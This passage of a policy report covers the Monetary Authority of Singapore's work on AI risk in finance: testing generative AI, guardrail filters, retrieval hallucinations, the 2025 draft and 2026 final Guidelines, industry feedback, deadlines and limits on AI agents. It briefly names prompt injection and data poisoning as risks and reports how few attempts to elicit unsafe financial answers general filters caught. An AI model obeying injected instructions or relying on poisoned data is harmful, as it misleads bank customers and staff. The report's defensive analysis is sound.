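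A later pilot suggests that public benchmarks are of limited use for testing finished applications. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes how outside specialists tested 17 generative AI applications, including ones from the banks Standard Chartered and UOB. The specialists rarely used ready-made benchmarks, except to test for unsafe content. Tests of Standard Chartered's tool, which drafts emails to wealth management clients, included measuring how often drafts contained hallucinations or contradictions and how similar the drafts were when the inputs stayed the same. The foundation did not ask to see any test results, so the pilot is evidence of how firms test these tools but not of how well the tools work.

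The more advanced banks in the MAS review built test sets from their own historical data or had experts write good answers for comparison. Such tests are much closer to the real task, but they are expensive, and small ones, like pilots, can miss rare errors. If experts check 300 randomly chosen summaries and find no serious mistakes, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%. At that rate, a bank that summarises 30,000 complaints a year would make 300 serious mistakes.

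Banks can check more answers by having another language model judge them, as many testers in the pilot did. But AI judges can disagree widely. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports a test in which two judges assessed the same 916 answers, and one labelled 65.2% of them hallucinatory while the other labelled 97.7%. These are not typical hallucination rates, but they show that a bank's choice of judge could determine whether a tool passes. All three judges in the test did agree that each of three repair methods reduced hallucinations. AI judges may therefore be more reliable for comparing two versions of a tool than for deciding whether either is good enough. AI Verify Foundation recommends calibrating them against human experts.

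### Filters and retrieved documents

Most banks also filtered the inputs and outputs of generative AI. An input filter might reject abusive requests or replace a customer's name with a placeholder, and an output filter might remove personal data or send a biased answer to a person for review. Some filters apply fixed rules, while others use AI. For uses that need extra accuracy, the Association of Banks in Singapore's *Handbook on Generative AI Guardrails in Banking* (2025) recommends tools that compare an answer with its source material and flag anything irrelevant.

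Rules work well for detecting things with a fixed format, such as identity card numbers, but improper financial advice is much harder to recognise. *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (2025) reports tests of four general-purpose AI filters on attempts to make financial question-answering systems produce unsafe answers. With default settings, the filters caught 7% to 22% of unsafe inputs and 1% to 12% of unsafe outputs. When the researchers added financial risks to the filters' instructions, the best result on inputs rose to 35%, but that filter also flagged 32.8% of ordinary business questions, which would make it hard for a bank to use.

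Specialised filters seem to do considerably better. Dou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FinGuard*, trained a small model to detect breaches of Chinese financial rules. They scored it with F1, a measure out of 100 that combines the share of violations caught with the share of flags that are correct. Their model scored 90.2 on users' questions and 85.4 on AI responses, against 78.7 and 64.1 for the best general-purpose model. The training and test examples came from the same process, which probably inflates the specialised model's scores. A bank in Singapore would also need a model trained on Singapore's rules. In 2.9% of the test cases, a harmless question led to a response that broke the rules, so a bank that filters only questions will miss some violations even if its filter is very good.

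Banks were also exploring retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches the bank's documents and gives the relevant passages to a language model, which uses them to answer. If an employee asks about the fee for closing an account early, the model can answer from the current fee schedule instead of its training data, and cite the page. MAS acknowledged that hallucinations could still occur. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on such systems, cites a study in which legal research tools that used retrieval hallucinated at rates of up to 33%. The system may retrieve a passage on the right topic that doesn't contain the answer, or several documents that contradict each other. For instance, if last year's fee schedule is still in the database, the model may quote an outdated fee and cite that schedule. An employee who checked the citation would find the same fee, and would have to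 notice the date to catch the error.

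## From the paper to the 2026 Guidelines

At the end of the 2024 paper, MAS said it was considering supervisory guidance for all financial institutions in the following year. On 13 November 2025 it published draft Guidelines on AI Risk Management and invited comments until 31 January 2026. It issued the final Guidelines on 7 October 2026. Firms have until 7 October 2028 to meet all of them, more than four years after MAS observed the banks' practices.

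### The 2025 draft

MAS had reviewed only banks, but it proposed to apply the Guidelines to all financial institutions, according to its release in Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025). Baker McKenzie's summary describes four parts:

1. Oversight: the board and senior management make sure that the firm identifies and controls AI risks, with consistent standards and clear accountability.
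2. Risk management systems: the firm identifies its AI, keeps an inventory and rates the risk of each use.
3. Life cycle controls: the firm applies controls in twelve areas, from data management to changing and retiring a system.
4. Capability and capacity: the firm has competent staff and adequate technology.

MAS scaled these demands to how a firm used AI. Every firm would need at least a basic policy. A firm that integrated AI into its business processes would also need the inventory and risk ratings, and its life cycle controls would depend on how relevant and risky each use was. For example, a small fund manager whose analysts sometimes ask a chatbot to summarise research papers might need only the policy, while an insurer that sets premiums with machine learning would need much more.

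A lot therefore depends on what counts as "integrated". The analysts might start pasting their summaries into letters to clients without anyone noticing that the use has changed. In its response of 30 January, the trade body ASIFMA (2026) argued that any tool able to generate client-facing content should count as integrated. This test would be easy to apply, but almost any chatbot can write a letter to a client, so it could cover many of the minor tools that ASIFMA wanted to exempt.

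Under the draft, firms would assess risk both before and after applying controls. This would have helped with the hypothetical credit-refusal model, which no longer needed independent validation once a loan officer reviewed its refusals. With both scores on record, a reviewer could see that the lower one depends entirely on how carefully the officer works. The bank would still need to choose which score to use when deciding how thoroughly to validate the model, and the higher one seems safer.

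MAS also named some dangers of generative AI. Techgoondu (2025) reported that they included prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model will read; data poisoning, in which someone corrupts data that a model relies on; leaks of customer data to outside tools; and copyright infringement.

Branches and subsidiaries of foreign firms could use their parents' risk frameworks, according to Mondaq. All firms would have 12 months to prepare once MAS issued the final text.

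### The handbooks of March 2026

A firm can agree with all the expectations in the draft without knowing how to meet them. Two sets of practical guidance came out in March 2026, while MAS was still reviewing comments on the draft.

On 20 March MAS released the AI Risk Management Toolkit, developed with the MindForge consortium of 24 firms. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector* (2026) describes its main document as a detailed handbook on putting a risk framework into practice. Case studies from the participating firms accompany it. The consortium also published an Executive Handbook, which Linklaters describes as a guide for firms at different levels of AI maturity. MLex's *Singapore rolls out AI risk management toolkit for financial institutions* (2026) lists the toolkit's topics as governance, risk assessment, life cycle controls and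 "enablers". These closely follow the four parts of the draft.

The consortium included insurers and capital market firms as well as banks, which partly addresses the complaint that MAS had drawn its good practices only from banks. The case studies should be more useful than the 2024 paper to a team that wants to copy a working process, but firms are unlikely to volunteer to publish their failures. Because the consortium wrote the toolkit to fit the draft, firms need to check its advice against the final text.

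The Association of Banks in Singapore published its *Handbook on Generative AI Guardrails in Banking* on 24 March, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management*. The handbook has a narrower subject than the toolkit. A bank might use the toolkit to decide that its complaint summariser is high-risk, and then use the handbook to choose a filter that compares each summary with the original complaint.

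### The three texts compared

The table compares the 2024 paper, the 2025 draft and the 2026 Guidelines. The last column relies on news reports and on Digital Policy Alert's summary of the final text. The dates in that column for the inventory, risk materiality and validation are based on the assumption that MAS kept each subject in the same part as in the draft.

| Subject | 2024 paper | 2025 draft | 2026 Guidelines |
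|---|---|---|---|
| Who it addresses | Mainly banks; other firms should refer to it | All financial institutions | All financial institutions |
| Force | Observations, with no legal force | A proposal | Supervisory expectations, not law |
| Board duties | None; describes oversight forums | Oversee AI risk with senior management; set up a committee if the firm's exposure is material | Set risk appetite, frameworks and policies with senior management |
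| Inventory | Most banks kept one | Required where AI is integrated into the business | Applies from October 2027 |
| Risk materiality | Most banks considered impact, complexity and reliance | The same three as a minimum, before and after controls | Applies from October 2027 |
| Validation | Most banks: independent for higher-risk AI, peer review for the rest | Independent review before deployment, in proportion to risk | Applies by October 2028 |
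| Third-party AI | Most banks extended their own controls as far as practicable | Controls to match the risk of the use | Firms accountable for it in the services they deliver |
| Generative AI | Early limits, mainly on tools for staff | Covered, with specific risks named | Covered |
| AI agents | Not covered | Acknowledged, but with little specific guidance | Covered; consultation on further guidance in 2027 |

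MAS carried over most of the paper's practices but changed their status. For example, the three dimensions that most banks used to rate AI became the minimum for any firm that needed ratings. MAS also carried over compensatory testing for cases where a supplier discloses too little. It kept kill switches too, which only a few of the reviewed banks had. A small insurer could therefore face questions about a control that many large banks lacked in 2024, although it can argue that its uses of AI are not risky enough to need one.

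The main additions MAS proposed include duties for the board and, for any firm whose overall AI risk was material, a dedicated cross-functional committee. MAS also added technology and cybersecurity controls, which the paper had left to other MAS documents, and expectations about staff competence and conduct. It covered technology infrastructure in enough detail to mention types of processor, and ASIFMA thought that detail would soon be out of date.

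The Guidelines set expectations instead of describing a review, so MAS no longer reports how many banks follow each practice. The 2024 paper is therefore still useful to a risk manager who has to persuade colleagues that a control is normal. Between the draft and the final text, MAS dropped the single 12-month transition period.

### What the industry asked for

MAS said that respondents strongly supported a principles-based approach proportionate to risk (Tan, 2026, *MAS issues AI risk management guidelines for Singapore finance sector*). ASIFMA supported the approach, but used most of its 13-page response to object to details or ask MAS to clarify them.

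ASIFMA's clearest success was on timing. It accepted 12 months on condition that MAS provided checklists, toolkits and templates, but it also asked MAS to consider a longer timetable, or one that phased in the inventory, life cycle controls and third-party governance. MAS gave firms a second year for life cycle controls, though apparently not for the inventory. This seems reasonable, because a firm needs to know what AI it has before it can decide which controls to apply.

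ASIFMA was less successful on AI from outside suppliers. It wanted the Guidelines to cover AI that a firm buys, but not AI that a supplier uses to provide some other service. Suppose a bank hires a translation agency, which uses a language model to translate letters to the bank's customers. Because the bank didn't buy the model, the translations would fall outside the Guidelines under ASIFMA's proposal, but a mistranslated repayment date would harm the customer as much as if the bank had bought it. CNA reported that the final text holds firms accountable for third-party AI in the services they deliver.

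ASIFMA's practical point is still partly valid, because the bank can't test a model that runs entirely inside the agency. But it could check a sample of the translated letters, which may be enough for a small supplier. ASIFMA also wanted suppliers to remain accountable for whatever they control. A bank can try to arrange this by contract, but it would still be accountable to MAS.

MAS seems to have moved some way towards ASIFMA's position on the board's role. ASIFMA had called the draft's list of board duties too granular and wanted directors to set the overall tone, strategy and risk appetite, leaving the details to committees and senior management. Tan's account of the final text lists risk appetite, frameworks, policies and procedures as duties of the board and senior management together, so it is still unclear how these duties are divided between them.

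ASIFMA also opposed the dedicated committee, because most firms already have risk or cybersecurity committees that could do the job. It asked MAS to let global or regional committees count, and to allow the senior officer responsible for AI risk to work outside Singapore. A regional committee may well know more about AI than a local one, especially if the parent company builds the models, but if it oversees a dozen countries, it may not spend much time on a problem that affects only customers in Singapore.

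Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists four expectations in the final text: oversight, managing risk across the life cycle, managing third-party AI, and applying the Guidelines in proportion to risk. These are too general to show whether MAS gave way on the committee or accepted ASIFMA's earlier objections to full inventory entries and to using complexity as a main measure of risk. Firms may tailor their approaches to their risk profiles, which could make some of these disputes less important in practice.

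Among its more technical requests, ASIFMA was right to ask when MAS expects a kill switch and when a milder control would do, such as limiting how many requests a system handles or sending its work to a backup. It also argued that firms can't realistically reproduce the results of even traditional machine learning models. This seems overstated, since a team with full development records can usually get very close. The objection is much stronger for a language model that a supplier may change without notice. Small pilots easily miss rare errors, so the weakest of these requests was to let firms move AI from a small pilot to deployment before they finish evaluating and testing it.

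### The timetable and the work that remains

The final Guidelines apply in two stages:

- From 7 October 2027, firms should meet sections 3 and 4, on oversight and risk management systems.
- By 7 October 2028, they should meet sections 5 and 6, on life cycle controls and capabilities.

A bank that already follows the 2024 paper has done much of the work for the first date, because it has a cross-functional forum, a definition of AI, an inventory and a method for rating risk. Its largest remaining task probably falls to its directors and senior managers, who need to set a risk appetite for AI and make clear who is accountable when a use exceeds it. They might decide, for example, that no model may refuse a loan without human review, or that no high-risk system may run with an overdue validation.

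The inventory may need work as well. Many of the reviewed banks tagged AI models in their ordinary model inventories, and such a list can easily miss an AI feature that a supplier has added to a document tool. If the final text follows the draft on ratings, the bank will also need to rate the risk of its AI before and after controls. If the bank's group includes an insurer or a fund manager in Singapore, that firm must also meet the Guidelines and may have no inventory yet.

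By the second date, the bank has to check each relevant use of AI against the life cycle controls. For models it built itself, its existing testing, validation and monitoring should cover most of these controls. Among those listed in the draft, it would probably have more to do on security, showing that human oversight works, and retiring systems it no longer needs. It would also have to show that the people who build and check its AI are competent, which is harder to document than a test result.

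AI from suppliers is likely to take longest, because the bank needs their cooperation. A three-year contract signed in January 2027 will still be running in October 2028, so it should include any clauses on audits or notice of changes from the start. The second date is also closer than it can look. If a bank with 300 uses of AI starts checking them only after the first date, it will have to finish almost six a week.

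### AI agents

The 2024 paper does not cover AI agents, and many of its controls fit them poorly. A bank can test a fraud model by comparing its scores with confirmed cases, but an agent may take many steps in one task, such as reading a client's instructions, looking up prices, choosing a fund and placing an order. If each of 20 steps has a 99% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the agent gets all 20 right only about 82% of the time. Human review at the end also protects less, because the agent may already have placed the order.

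ASIFMA noticed this gap. It thought MAS's draft acknowledged agents but still relied on assumptions from traditional machine learning. It asked for guidance on how to monitor each agent in a system and how an error might grow as it passes from one agent to the next. It also objected to treating every agent as inherently complex, since giving them all the same rating doesn't help a firm decide which ones to worry about.

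In July 2026, MAS proposed safeguards for agents in areas such as wealth management and client engagement, which could mean more safety checks before an agent carries out a task, according to CNA. Such checks make sense for actions that are hard to undo, but staff who have to approve every step may start approving them without proper review. MAS then confirmed that the Guidelines would cover agents alongside other AI, as Fintech News Singapore reported, and the final text does. Tan reports that MAS will consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance on agents would be useful. Firms may therefore have to prepare for the October 2027 date before they know what else MAS will expect of their agents.

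One option is to limit what an agent can do, whatever it decides. According to Tan (2026), in *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon*, the former head of MAS called in November for banks and wealth managers to curb agents' autonomy over clients' money. He asked why an agent should have looser boundaries than an experienced portfolio manager. Portfolio managers typically have limits on what they can buy and how much. Similar limits on an agent would cap the loss from a mistake even if nobody could explain it. They work less well when many agents fail together. If a bank lets an agent trade up to S$10,000 a day for each of 5,000 clients, one fault in the underlying model could affect S$50 million of daily trades.

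Customers have also begun to use their own agents. Goh (2026) reported on 19 November, in *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details, warns MAS chief*, that Chia Der Jiun, the head of MAS, had warned consumers not to share their login details with agents because safeguards were still too weak. An agent with a customer's password can generally do whatever the customer can do online, and the bank may be unable to tell them apart. MAS plans to develop a common "know your agent" protocol that would let banks check an agent's identity and authority. A customer might then authorise an agent to pay bills but not to transfer savings. The bank's own AI inventory would help little here, because the agent belongs to the customer.
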